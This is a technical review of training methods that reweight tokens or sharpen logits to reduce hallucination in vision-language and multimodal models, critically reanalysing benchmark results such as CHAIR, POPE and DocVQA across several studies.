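No one appears to have published a replication of FocusL or M2K-VDG. There also appears to be no test of logit sharpening on a current multimodal model or on a benchmark for audio-visual hallucination.

The closest later work is on text. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, developed a method that adjusts the softmax temperature for each token according to how much the model's prediction changes from layer to layer. They turn the vectors at every earlier layer into a prediction and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final prediction and these earlier ones. The result tends to be high where the model has to recall a fact, such as the name "Isaac Newton", and low for words such as "was". The temperature is then

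T = T₀ × (1/2)^(score ÷ σ)

where σ sets the strength and T₀ makes the temperature 1 at the average score. A token that scores σ above the average gets a temperature of 0.5, which doubles its logits, and one that scores σ below it gets a temperature of 2, which halves them. FocusL and M2K-VDG, by contrast, sharpen the softmax at almost every token.

This score doesn't depend on the label token, so the model can use the same temperatures when it generates text, which avoids the mismatch between training and generation that affects anchor weights. Luo and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on HalluDial, a dataset of dialogues based on supplied knowledge. BERTScore was 66.74 with ordinary training, 70.44 with the adjusted temperatures only in training, and 76.81 with them in both training and generation.

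Most of the gain came when generation also used the adjusted temperatures, but Luo and colleagues did not test adjusted generation alone on this dataset. They also tested the training method on only one small model and measured its accuracy only by BERTScore, which measures similarity rather than truth. The token score reflects how the model draws on knowledge stored in its own layers, not how it depends on a passage or a video. The experiment is stronger evidence for token-specific temperatures in general than for anchor tokens.

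Most current methods for weighting tokens in text training multiply the loss by a weight. *PriFT* (2026) compares several of these methods, and some have the opposite effect to M2K-VDG's difficulty score. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, for example, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model assigns to that token. Labels with probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245 get those same values as weights, so the method reduces the influence of hard tokens, whereas the difficulty score increases it.

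Suitable tests for audio-visual models now exist. Rong and colleagues assembled 3,540 difficult examples from six datasets, including AVHBench and CMM, which cover errors models make when handling sound and picture together. On the CMM examples, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had an F1 score of 70.1% on its own and 82.2% with their method, which corrects answers after the model has written them. They compared only methods applied at inference, none of which changes the training loss.

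## Tests of loss multiplication in image models

Researchers have tested loss multiplication far more than logit sharpening, mostly on models that answer questions about images. The tests mainly measure accuracy at tasks such as reading documents, interpreting charts and locating objects. A model could improve at all of these and still describe a dog that is not in the photograph. Among the teams that weight tokens in supervised training, only Lee and Hwang, and Shen and colleagues, appear to have counted invented objects in descriptions of everyday images.

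### Contrastive Alignment on nine models

In 2024 Xiao and colleagues tested CAL on nine models: LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT in two sizes each, and five versions of Mini-Gemini. CAL weights the loss at each token by how much the image raises that token's logit. Compared with ordinary training, it raised 54 of 63 scores for answering questions about images and 33 of 36 for captioning and locating objects. The table gives results for LLaVA-NeXT-13B.

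| Benchmark | Task | Ordinary training | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | questions about documents | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| ChartQA | questions about charts | 63.8 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench | reading text, out of 1,000 | 553 | 574 |
| TextVQA | questions about text in photographs | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| TextCaps | captions that mention visible text (CIDEr) | 118.2 | 124.4 |
| COCO | ordinary captions (CIDEr) | 118.5 | 120.6 |
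| RefCOCOg | locating a described object | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| ScienceQA | science questions with images | 71.8 | 71.5 |

Gains in reading text fit the method's purpose, because a model can rarely guess a printed number or name from the preceding words. A misread number is also a claim the image doesn't support, so fewer reading errors may mean less hallucination of that kind. But the document and chart questions all have answers in the image, so these scores don't measure how often a model describes things that are absent.

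The gain on charts may have another cause. In Xiao and colleagues' formulas, a 200-token caption counts as much as a hundred 2-token answers in ordinary training, but only as much as one such answer in CAL, because CAL's weights add up to 1 within each answer. If the training code follows the formulas, CAL shifts training from long captions towards short answers, which the document and chart tests require. LLaVA-NeXT's training data contained both. The paper has no control with equal weights that add up to 1 within each answer, which would isolate this effect.

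A test of different limits on CAL's scores is consistent with this explanation.

| Lower and upper limit | DocVQA | ChartQA | OCRBench | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 78.4 | 63.8 | 553 | 79.8 |
| 0 and none | 79.4 | 66.6 | 563 | 79.4 |
| 0 and 5 | 80.4 | 66.3 | 570 | 79.7 |
| 1 and none | 79.1 | 66.8 | 571 | 78.5 |
| 1 and 5 (CAL) | 80.1 | 67.2 | 574 | 80.4 |

On ChartQA, all four settings beat ordinary training by at least 2.5 points, and their scores vary by less than a point, although they distribute the weight within an answer quite differently. The choice of limits matters more on RefCOCOg, where only the final setting beats ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues write that CAL still improves on ordinary training with a lower limit of zero, which removes most tokens unrelated to the image from the loss, but this is true only of the three reading tests and not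 of RefCOCOg.

### Other variants, training stages and swapped captions

The gain on COCO captions depends on how CAL computes its token scores. Xiao and colleagues tested three variants that hide part of the image when computing these scores, two that blur the whole image, and one that does not average each token's score with its neighbours'. All six variants scored between 114.6 and 117.7 on COCO, below the 118.5 of ordinary training. The gain on TextCaps is less sensitive to these changes, since all six variants beat ordinary training there, with results from 118.9 to 123.8.

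The results without averaging are doubtful because they are identical, on six of seven benchmarks, to those of a separate experiment in which CAL started from a fully trained model. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, which weakens the finding that the starting model makes no significant difference.

LLaVA models are trained in two stages. The first normally trains only the adapter, on image captions, and the second also trains the language model, on questions and instructions. Using CAL in the first stage alone barely changed DocVQA (78.5 against 78.4) and lowered TextCaps from 118.1 to 116.7. Using it in the second stage alone gave 79.9 on DocVQA and 124.8 on TextCaps, almost the same as using it in both. Adding CAL to the first stage as well as the second raised OCRBench from 564 to 574.

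Xiao and colleagues also tested whether CAL protects a model from false labels. They swapped the captions or answers of 10%, 20% or 30% of the training images with those of other images. As the share of swapped pairs rose, scores on COCO captions, DocVQA, TextVQA and OCRBench fell markedly with ordinary training and less with CAL.

CAL cannot achieve this by ignoring the swapped answers, because the weights in every answer add up to 1. If a caption about a beach is paired with a photograph of a bus, nearly all its words score low, the lower limit makes their weights equal, and the caption as a whole counts as much as any other. The protection more likely comes from the correct pairs, where words that depend on the image have more influence. Swapped captions are also much easier to detect than plausible false labels, such as "fork" for a set table that has none. CAL may even increase the weight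 of such labels.

### POPE and MME

CAL's only test for invented objects is in an appendix, which gives scores on POPE and on MME, a broader set of yes-or-no questions. Xiao and colleagues describe the results as comparable with those of ordinary training.

| Model | POPE, ordinary | POPE, CAL | MME, ordinary | MME, CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Gemini 2B | 85.7 | 85.8 | 1335 | 1333 |
| Mini-Gemini 7B | 85.7 | 87.5 | 1551 | 1509 |
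| Mini-Gemini 13B | 86.2 | 86.4 | 1550 | 1506 |
| Mini-Gemini-HD 7B | 85.7 | 87.0 | 1521 | 1531 |
| Mini-Gemini-HD 13B | 86.3 | 86.4 | 1633 | 1582 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 86.2 | 85.5 | 1468 | 1500 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 85.7 | 85.8 | 1574 | 1567 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 86.8 | 86.7 | 1514 | 1490 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 87.2 | 87.2 | 1574 | 1606 |

POPE rose by 0.3 points on average, almost entirely because of the two 7B versions of Mini-Gemini. MME fell in six of the nine models, by 11 points on average. Differences of this size on MME mean little, because Xiao and colleagues' ordinary run of LLaVA-1.5 13B differs from the model's published score by 51 points, as much as the largest effect of CAL.

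LLaVA-NeXT-13B gained 3.4 points on ChartQA and 6.2 on TextCaps, but its POPE score did not change. Evidently, a model can get better at reading charts and signs without making fewer false claims about objects. However, POPE may be too narrow to detect an improvement, since it has no description tasks, and there are no CHAIR results for CAL that would show whether such claims decreased.

### A rerun on newer language models

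Tan and colleagues retested CAL in 2025 as a comparison for their method, Decoupled Proxy Alignment (DPA). They trained models built on three language models with three caption datasets: BLIP-LCS (short captions from the web), ShareGPT4V-PT (long captions from GPT-4) and PixMo-Cap (captions from human annotators). Each table cell gives the average over eight benchmarks, first with ordinary training and then with CAL.

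| Language model | BLIP-LCS | ShareGPT4V-PT | PixMo-Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 → 49.3 | 49.0 → 51.0 | 52.4 → 52.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6 → 46.3 | 47.0 → 46.0 | 47.2 → 49.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.1 → 46.3 | 48.2 → 47.4 | 51.6 → 50.8 |

CAL lowered the average in four of the nine settings. Two of those results depend on one benchmark, MMVP, which has only 150 pairs of questions about fine visual details. CAL's MMVP score was 8.0 points lower with Qwen and BLIP-LCS, and 10.6 points lower with Gemma and PixMo-Cap. Without MMVP, CAL would lower the average only with Llama and Gemma on ShareGPT4V-PT.

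The gains in reading text mostly recurred with the other models, but they were smaller. DocVQA and OCRBench scores each rose in eight of the nine settings, by an average of 0.4 and 7 points, compared with 1.7 and 21 for LLaVA-NeXT-13B in the original study. The team behind the rerun has a competing method, but a small average benefit that is largest for reading is consistent with the original results.

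### What the proxy adds and what the weighting adds

DPA addresses what Tan and colleagues call language prior conflict. Captions differ in style from a language model's own writing, so training may teach the model to imitate that style instead of connecting words with the image. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the long GPT-4 captions, its loss rose on words for visible things. In one example, "soccer" and "ball" became harder to predict, while "captures" and "a lively scene of" became easier.

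DPA therefore has three stages:

1. The language model trains on the captions alone, without images, and becomes a "proxy" that already writes in their style. This stage uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.
2. The proxy is frozen while the adapter trains on images and captions.
3. The original language model replaces the proxy and trains together with the adapter on questions and instructions.

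The second and third stages also use CMO, which weights tokens based on the difference in their probability with and without the image. DPA beat ordinary training in all nine settings, by 1.8 points on average. Tan and colleagues conclude that adjusting token weights is not enough to separate language habits from learning about images, but their own comparisons suggest that weighting accounts for most of the improvement. The table gives the averages for ShareGPT4V-PT, with the average for CMO alone calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

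| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 49.0 | 47.0 | 48.2 |
| CAL alone | 51.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| CMO alone | 51.4 | not reported | not reported |
| proxy alone | 50.7 | 45.8 | 49.2 |
| proxy and CAL | 51.5 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| proxy and CMO (DPA) | 51.7 | 49.9 | 50.0 |

With Qwen, CMO alone provides 2.4 of DPA's 2.7 points, and adding the proxy contributes only 0.3. With Llama, the proxy alone lowers the average by 1.2 points, and CMO then raises it by 4.1. The proxy contributes slightly more than CMO only with Gemma. Results for CMO alone on Llama and Gemma would show whether the proxy helps enough to justify its extra training stage.

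When both use the proxy, CMO outperforms CAL with all three language models, by 0.2 points with Qwen, 2.7 with Llama and 1.1 with Gemma. The comparison gives only one figure for each setting, so it is only weak evidence for using probabilities rather than logits.

As with CAL, most of CMO's benefit comes from the final stage. With Qwen and BLIP-LCS, the average is 49.7 for the proxy alone, 50.0 with CMO in the second stage, 51.0 with CMO in the third, and 51.1 with both. But setting the lower limit to zero hurts CMO much more than CAL. Changing the limit from 0.05 to 0 cut CMO's average from 51.1 to 44.7, well below the 49.9 from ordinary training. Most tokens have a probability difference close to zero, so a limit of zero removes much of each answer from training, and the model apparently has to train on those tokens to perform well.

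DPA's advantage in larger models varies by benchmark. With a 32-billion-parameter language model, the average on four general benchmarks fell from 58.2 to 58.0, while the average on four tests of visual detail rose from 54.6 to 56.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one visual test, MMVP, as the other three changed by 0.3 points or less.

None of the eight benchmarks measures fabrication. The closest is NaturalBench, which tests models on the same questions about two images that require different answers, so a model that relies only on the wording of the questions cannot get them all right. DPA raised the NaturalBench score in all nine settings, by 1.8 points on average, while CAL left the average unchanged. DPA therefore probably makes models use the image more when they answer, but correct answers to these questions are weak evidence of what a model makes up when it describes an image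 freely.

### Fixed lists of important words

Tan and colleagues found that DPA did worse than ordinary training with 5% or 10% of the data, but better with 25% or more. They suggest that a model with so little training cannot yet identify which words depend on the image. Choosing the important words in advance avoids this problem, because the loss weights then do not depend on the model.

In *Weighting What Matters*, Weers, Rueckert and Menten (2026) used such lists to train a model that writes reports on retinal scans. One list has 22 diagnostic words, such as "drusen" (deposits under the retina), "fluid" and "healthy". The other has 34 words for quantity or extent, including "thick", "several" and "no". They gave each listed word a weight of 2, 3.5 or 6 and every other word a weight of 1, then divided the total loss by the sum of the weights. Confusing "no drusen" with "multiple drusen"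 therefore raises the loss more than writing "image" instead of "scan".

The test checks whether 86 generated reports correctly identify the stage of macular degeneration, an eye disease, and whether each of eight signs of disease is present. The scores are F1 averaged over categories and range from 0 to 1.

| Share of training data | Disease stage, ordinary | Disease stage, weighted | Signs of disease, ordinary | Signs of disease, weighted |
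|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.308 | 0.348 | 0.232 | 0.230 |
| 3% | 0.337 | 0.358 | 0.289 | 0.304 |
| 10% | 0.422 | 0.490 | 0.329 | 0.348 |
| 30% | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.336 | 0.413 |
| 100% | 0.481 | 0.573 | 0.385 | 0.429 |

Weighting helped in nine of ten comparisons. For disease stage, weighted training on 10% of the data matched ordinary training on all of it, which is the basis for the claim that the method can save 90% of the data. For signs of disease, weighted training needed 30% of the data to match ordinary training on the full set. Weers and colleagues tuned the weighted method more, choosing the best of twelve combinations of learning rate and weight, compared with four learning rates for ordinary training. They made these choices before the final test, so the extra tuning probably explains only part of the gain.

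These scores measure clinical accuracy, so inventing fluid and missing it both lower F1. Weers and colleagues do not count the two errors separately. The lists also don't measure how much a word depends on the image. If a report has already mentioned "late" disease, the model may be able to guess "atrophic" from the text, but "atrophic" still gets its full extra weight.

Some methods for chest X-ray reports penalise missed findings more than invented ones during training. *LLM-RG4* (2024) raises the weight of whole sentences that report a disease as present or uncertain, and *SURE-Med* (2025) raises it further if the disease is rare. Neither method raises the weight of sentences that rule a disease out. Since loss multiplication makes a model use the upweighted words more often than the reference reports do, these weights could increase invented findings while reducing missed ones. Weers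 and colleagues avoid an obvious bias of this kind by including "no", "healthy" and "normal" in their lists.

*Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) also gives extra weight to clinical findings in chest X-ray reports and to the token that ends the report. The CheXbert score, which compares the diseases mentioned in the generated and reference reports, was 43.6 with these weights and 30.7 with equal weights in the same method. CIDEr, a wording score, rose only from 6.1 to 7.5. The two weights changed together, so part of the gain may come from reports that end at a better point. Raising the weight of the findings from 8 to 10 lowered both the wording and the clinical scores. Like F1 on the retinal reports, the overall CheXbert score does not separate invented diseases from missed ones.

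Words can also get fixed weights from their frequency. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RGBX-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL to find an object in pictures from a normal camera paired with a thermal, depth or event camera (which records changes in brightness). The training texts describe how to reason from each kind of picture. For each word, the method compares its share P of all words in the texts for one sensor with its share Q in the texts for the others:

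score = P × ln(P ÷ Q)

If "infrared" makes up 1% of the words in the thermal texts and 0.01% elsewhere, its score is 0.046. A word that is equally common everywhere scores zero. The scores are normalised for each sensor and then multiplied by the loss. They reflect how typical a word is of a sensor and are computed without checking the word against the picture, so "infrared" gets the same weight whether or not the sentence containing it is true.

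| Correctly located objects | Thermal | Depth | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, equal weights | 13.6% | 17.1% | 22.7% |
| First stage, word weights | 13.8% | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| After reinforcement learning, equal weights | 37.0% | 36.7% | 55.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, word weights | 39.3% | 42.1% | 57.1% |

The weights apply only in the first stage, where they raised accuracy by a point or less. The larger differences appear after reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of word weights. Wu and colleagues attribute these differences to reasoning better suited to each sensor, but two reinforcement learning runs can also differ by chance. An object counts as correctly located if the predicted box overlaps enough with the true one. Wu and colleagues did not check whether the reasoning describes things that are not in the pictures.

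### Training only on words that pass a threshold

Lee and Hwang use weights of only 0 and 1. They rank the training examples by Visual Information Gain, the average drop in loss when the model receives the image, and keep the top 70%. The lowest gain among these examples becomes the threshold for individual tokens. Tokens with a lower gain stay in the text but do not count towards the loss.

The same rule affects models very differently. For LLaVA-1.5 7B the threshold is −0.021, so a token counts unless the image lowers its probability by more than about 2%. Words such as "the" mostly remain, and the method mainly removes labels that the image makes less likely. For LLaVA-1.5 13B the threshold is 0.046, so a token counts only if the image raises its probability by at least about 5%. That excludes most function words and leaves a fifth of the original tokens, so only the 13B model comes close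 to training on anchor tokens alone.

Unlike the studies described so far, this one reports several measures of hallucination. MMHal has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucination, and GPT-4 grades the answers. Each arrow goes from the figure for ordinary training to the figure for selective training.

| Model | Tokens in the loss | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | MMHal hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
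| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58.6M → 38.5M | 52.9% → 47.0% | 15.0% → 12.8% | 71.3% → 62.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 58.6M → 12.1M | 52.0% → 48.2% | 13.2% → 13.2% | 67.1% → 63.1% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 60.3M → 39.2M | 28.1% → 25.7% | 7.9% → 6.6% | 71.0% → 66.1% |

Nearly every figure improved, as did all four measures of general visual understanding. Each difference on MMHal amounts to only four to eight answers. Other methods reduce CHAIR much more. LACING, which changes the model's attention mechanism as well as its training, lowered CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5 7B to 30.9%, and to 28.1% when combined with selective training.

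POPE provides a further check because Lee and Hwang report both accuracy and F1 on it. Half the questions concern absent objects, so accuracy and F1 together determine how often a model wrongly answers "yes" and how often it wrongly answers "no". The estimates below are approximate because the published figures are averages over several versions of the test.

| Model | "Yes" for absent objects | "No" for present objects |
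|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23% → 26% | 5% → 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 25% → 18% | 4% → 8% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 24% → 14% | 4% → 12% |

The smaller LLaVA confirmed absent objects slightly more often, although its accuracy hardly changed and its F1 rose. The other two models made fewer false claims but missed more real objects. Selective training may therefore have changed these models' tendency to answer "yes" as well as their ability to recognize objects.

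A test with misleading text gives better evidence that the models rely less on words. Lee and Hwang asked questions about images and added a false description that pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 42.3% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, from 36.8% to 42.9% for the 13B version, and from 30.5% to 39.3% for ShareGPT4V. Without the false description, it rose by less than a percentage point for each model. The models learned to rely more on the image when the text contradicted it. This is close to what the theory behind anchor weights predicts, although a false description in the prompt differs from a language prior.

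It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing tokens and how much from choosing examples, because Lee and Hwang report this comparison twice with different figures. In the main text, CHAIR_S falls from 52.9% to 50.2% with selected examples and to 49.1% when token selection is added. In the appendix, it falls to 52.1% and then to 47.0%. Token selection therefore contributes 1.1 points in the main text and 5.1 in the appendix.

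The results on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, are also puzzling. Lee and Hwang write that selecting examples, without dropping any of their tokens, beat ordinary training on every benchmark in the main comparison, but on MMBench it scored 57.6 and ordinary training scored 65.5. Training on the same examples without the low-scoring tokens scored 66.3.

A more serious problem for the CHAIR results is that Lee and Hwang report neither description length nor object recall, and CHAIR scores can improve simply because descriptions get shorter. Selection changes the average length of the training examples from about 94 tokens in the full dataset to 117 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 66 for the 13B version. In the 13B model, fewer descriptions contained an invented object, but the share of object mentions that were invented did not change. This would happen if the model simply mentioned fewer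 objects.

The published examples fit this explanation. After ordinary training, LLaVA-1.5 7B invented a dining table and two people when asked to describe a painting of a dog dressed as the Mona Lisa. After selective training it invented neither, but its description shrank from about 95 words to 55. The 13B model stopped inventing three people in the background, but it also stopped mentioning the mountains and river that are in the painting.

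## Whether learning more from grounded tokens means fabricating less

The case for anchor weights as a remedy for hallucination rests on four claims:

1. Models fabricate because they follow the language prior instead of the image, video or audio.
2. Ordinary training, which gives every label token equal weight, teaches models too little about the tokens that depend on the input.
3. Extra weight on those tokens makes a model use its input more.
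4. A model that uses its input more fabricates less.

Even if the weights make the model learn more from grounded tokens, it may not invent fewer objects. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They weighted tokens in opposite directions and counted invented objects each time. One set of runs put extra weight on image-positive tokens, which the image makes more likely. The other put it on image-negative tokens, which become more likely when noise hides the image. By the argument above, the image-positive weights should reduce fabrication, but the image-negative weights did so more reliably.

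### How far the language prior is to blame

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which introduced POPE, found that models tend to hallucinate objects that are common in their training data or that often appear with the objects in the picture. The language prior could explain this, but a model could also make the same error by recognising a kitchen in the picture and inferring that it contains a fork.

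In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether LLaVA-1.5's errors come from its vision encoder or its language model. They took the POPE questions it had answered wrongly and checked whether the encoder alone could detect the object, by comparing the encoder's vector for the image with the vector for "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. This test was right 83% of the time, so they concluded that the fault lies mainly in the language model.

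The reported precision (83.7%) and recall (98.3%) weaken that conclusion. Together with the accuracy, they imply that about 82% of the wrong answers concerned objects in the picture that LLaVA missed. The rest concerned absent objects that LLaVA wrongly identified as present, and the encoder test also classified about 85% of those as present. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the language model causes omissions. For invented objects, the results suggest that either the encoder is at fault or the test classifies objects as present too easily.

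Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, changed the encoder or its input instead. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE fell from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2% when they added noise to the image, reduced its resolution or used a weaker encoder, and rose to 86.4% with a stronger encoder. Accuracy again counts both invented and missed objects as errors, but it clearly depends on what the model can see.

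For attributes, the evidence covers only inventions. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three models whether objects had colours, materials or states that they did not have, then repeated each question with a blank grey image to estimate the prior. How strongly a model leaned towards "yes" with the blank image barely predicted whether it would wrongly say "yes" with the real one (correlations of 0.07 to 0.18). They report correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 for what they call the visual signal, which is the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits when the model has the image. But that gap decides the answer, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed, and the weak result for the blank image is more informative. Among colours, though, words with a stronger prior towards "yes" also had more false positives (a correlation of 0.42). Materials showed no such link.

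Comparisons of real and invented objects can also mislead. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention LLaVA-1.5-7B gives the image when it names an object. On average, the model gave the image more attention when naming real objects than invented ones. However, attention to the image falls as a description goes on, and invented objects tend to come late. At most positions, attention to the image was as high or higher for invented objects. The same problem may affect the finding in *Not All Tokens See Equally* that words for absent objects depend less on the image, since that was also an average. This does not refute the link with the language prior, because attention is a poor guide to what changes a prediction, but comparisons need to control for position.

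The language prior is probably one of several causes of fabrication, so weights that counter only the prior could remove only part of the problem.

### Opposite weights in five settings

Shen and colleagues trained four models, one of them on two datasets. Each cell in the table gives the results for ordinary training, image-positive weights and image-negative weights, in that order. CHAIR and recall are percentages.

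| Model and training data | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-Detail 23k | 54.2 / 56.8 / 51.2 | 15.9 / 16.5 / 15.5 | 78.3 / 78.6 / 78.4 | 102.1 / 102.5 / 101.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-Instruct 150k | 57.0 / 52.2 / 48.8 | 16.9 / 14.8 / 13.7 | 78.7 / 79.3 / 77.6 | 105.3 / 99.6 / 99.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, LLaVA-Detail 23k | 54.6 / 52.4 / 51.0 | 15.3 / 15.7 / 15.2 | 77.3 / 77.8 / 76.6 | 105.2 / 105.1 / 105.4 |
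| PaliGemma 3B, LLaVA-Detail 23k | 51.0 / 52.8 / 47.8 | 15.3 / 15.6 / 14.6 | 76.3 / 79.1 / 74.4 | 100.7 / 100.5 / 101.0 |
| Bunny 8B, SVIT-Detail 71k | 44.4 / 44.0 / 40.4 | 8.7 / 8.5 / 8.5 | 74.4 / 75.9 / 73.5 | 350.1 / 343.8 / 353.4 |

Image-negative weights lowered CHAIR_S in all five settings, by 3.0 to 8.2 points. Image-positive weights raised recall in all five, but they raised CHAIR_I in only three and CHAIR_S in two, and lowered CHAIR_S in the other three. Shen and colleagues' claim that emphasising image-positive tokens increases both recall and hallucination is therefore stronger than their results allow. The results do support the weaker claim that CHAIR_S was higher with image-positive than with image-negative weights in every setting, by 1.4 to 5.6 points.

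The benefit of image-negative weights looks smaller on other measures. CHAIR_I fell by 3.2 points with LLaVA-Instruct, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 in the other four settings. FaithScore, which splits a description into simple statements and has another model check each against the image, fell slightly in three settings and rose by at most a point in the other two. Since FaithScore covers colours, counts and relations as well as objects, there is little sign that the models fabricated these details less often.

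Image-negative weights raised the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B trained on LLaVA-Instruct from 59.9% to 64.2%, and its F1 from 71.2% to 73.4%. These figures imply that the model said "yes" to about 70% of questions about absent objects, down from 79%, and still recognised nearly all the objects that were present. The reduction is real, but the model still answers "yes" to most questions. When the training data consisted mostly of short answers, accuracy rose only from 85.4% to 85.9%. There are no POPE results for image-positive weights.

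Four further comparisons started from models that had already had instruction training. Image-negative weights again gave a lower CHAIR_S than ordinary training in all four, by about 6 points for both LLaVA models, 3.6 for Bunny and 0.4 for PaliGemma. Recall also fell in every comparison.

### Seeing more and inventing as much

The rise in recall supports the claims that models learn too little from image-dependent tokens when all tokens are weighted equally, and that giving those tokens more weight helps. With image-positive weights, models named 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points more of the objects present, in descriptions of about the same length or slightly shorter. Some of this gain could come from lucky guesses, since a model that names more objects will name more real ones by chance. Lee and Hwang's test with misleading text is better evidence that weighting can make a model rely on the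 image, because selective training made models much harder to mislead.

The weak point in the argument is the inference that a model that makes more use of the input will fabricate less. PaliGemma had the largest gain in recall, but its CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I, which measure hallucinated objects, also rose. A model can evidently learn to describe more of what is in a picture without fabricating less.

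Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, found the same with a different kind of training. They trained models to link phrases to regions of the image, which is a direct way to teach them to use the image. When they added captions that give the location of each object, a Vicuna-based model's accuracy at locating described objects rose from 61.9% to 73.7%, while its CHAIR_I on COCO captions went from 3.4% to 3.6%. Models built on Llama-3 and Phi-3 also became much better at locating objects, and their CHAIR_I changed by about 0.2 points in either direction. In one example, a model described a nonexistent woman in a painting and drew a box around her.

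Better visual input, as opposed to more reliance on the same input, does seem to reduce fabrication. In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a LLaVA model images at three resolutions and asked for detailed descriptions. As the resolution rose from 112 to 336 pixels a side, CHAIR_I fell from 21.7% to 16.0%. The descriptions stayed about the same length and covered slightly more of the objects present. Anchor weights add no visual detail and can only change how the model uses the detail it has.

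### Shen and colleagues' explanation

About 95% of invented objects appeared within three tokens of an image-invariant token, so Shen and colleagues infer that these inventions come from language habits, often by completing a familiar pair of objects. They give two reasons why extra weight on image-negative tokens helps. First, these tokens are mostly words that do not name objects, and they lie further from the inventions. Second, the extra weight on them reduces the weight on all other tokens, where the inventions occur.

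The 95% figure is weak evidence, since almost any word has an image-invariant token nearby. As for the second reason, both weightings reduce the influence of image-invariant tokens, so that reduction cannot explain why their results differed. The image-negative formula also treats image-positive and image-invariant tokens identically, giving extra influence only to labels that the image makes less likely.

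One possible reason those labels reduce fabrication is that they often occur where the picture has led the model to expect an object but the reference answer has something else. Suppose a model that recognises a laid table expects "fork" after "a plate and a", but the caption has "napkin". The picture lowers the probability of "napkin", so the token counts as image-negative, and extra training on it makes "fork" less likely. This would discourage the model from naming expected objects, whether or not they are there. Recall fell in four of the five settings, which fits this explanation, but Shen and colleagues did not test it.

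Lee and Hwang's results make any explanation based on these tokens harder to accept. CHAIR_S fell in their 7B model when training mostly left out the labels that the image makes less likely, and it also fell when Shen and colleagues gave such labels more weight. Both accounts could be true if the two methods work differently, but chance or something the methods share could also have lowered the scores.

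### Single runs and a doubtful baseline

Each of Shen and colleagues' results comes from one training run with one random seed. The CHAIR_S figures in their main comparison are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images, so a fall of three points would mean 15 fewer descriptions with an invented object. If each result were independent and decided by chance, all five would favour image-negative weights one time in 32. Chance agreement is more likely than that because the settings share models, data and the seed.

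Their data-filtering experiment gives a better idea of the noise. They summed the dependence scores of all the tokens in each LLaVA-Instruct example, then removed either the examples with the highest totals, those with the lowest, or a random selection. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on the rest with the ordinary loss.

| Examples removed | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.0 | 16.9 | 78.7 |
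| random 10% | 52.8 | 15.3 | 78.6 |
| random 20% | 50.4 | 14.7 | 78.3 |
| lowest 10% | 49.2 | 14.2 | 78.3 |
| lowest 20% | 46.8 | 13.3 | 78.4 |
| highest 10% | 44.4 | 12.9 | 76.9 |
| highest 20% | 48.4 | 14.5 | 75.2 |

Removing a random tenth of the data lowered CHAIR_S by 4.2 points from a baseline of 57.0, and removing a random fifth lowered it by 6.6. Image-negative weights lowered it by 8.2. Every change that Shen and colleagues made to this training run lowered the score, including the image-positive weights. Either less training on this dataset reduces hallucination, or the baseline run scored badly by chance. In both cases, the most impressive result for image-negative weights probably overstates their benefit.

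Filtering did not work consistently better at either end of the scale. Removing the 20% of examples that depend least on the image gave a lower CHAIR_S and higher recall than either removing the 20% that depend most or using image-negative weighting. But removing only the 10% that depend most gave the lowest CHAIR_S of all, and removing the next 10% as well raised it, which is hard to explain except as noise.

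Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) got a different result for random removal in an earlier experiment, reported in *Less is More*. They trained the original LLaVA 7B on the same dataset, and removing a random 20% left CHAIR_S almost unchanged (35.4% and 35.5%). But CHAIR_I fell from 13.8% to 11.8% and average length rose from 57.8 to 68.9, so the two runs were not really equivalent. They also found that CHAIR scores rise and fall during ordinary training, so when training stops can also affect the result.

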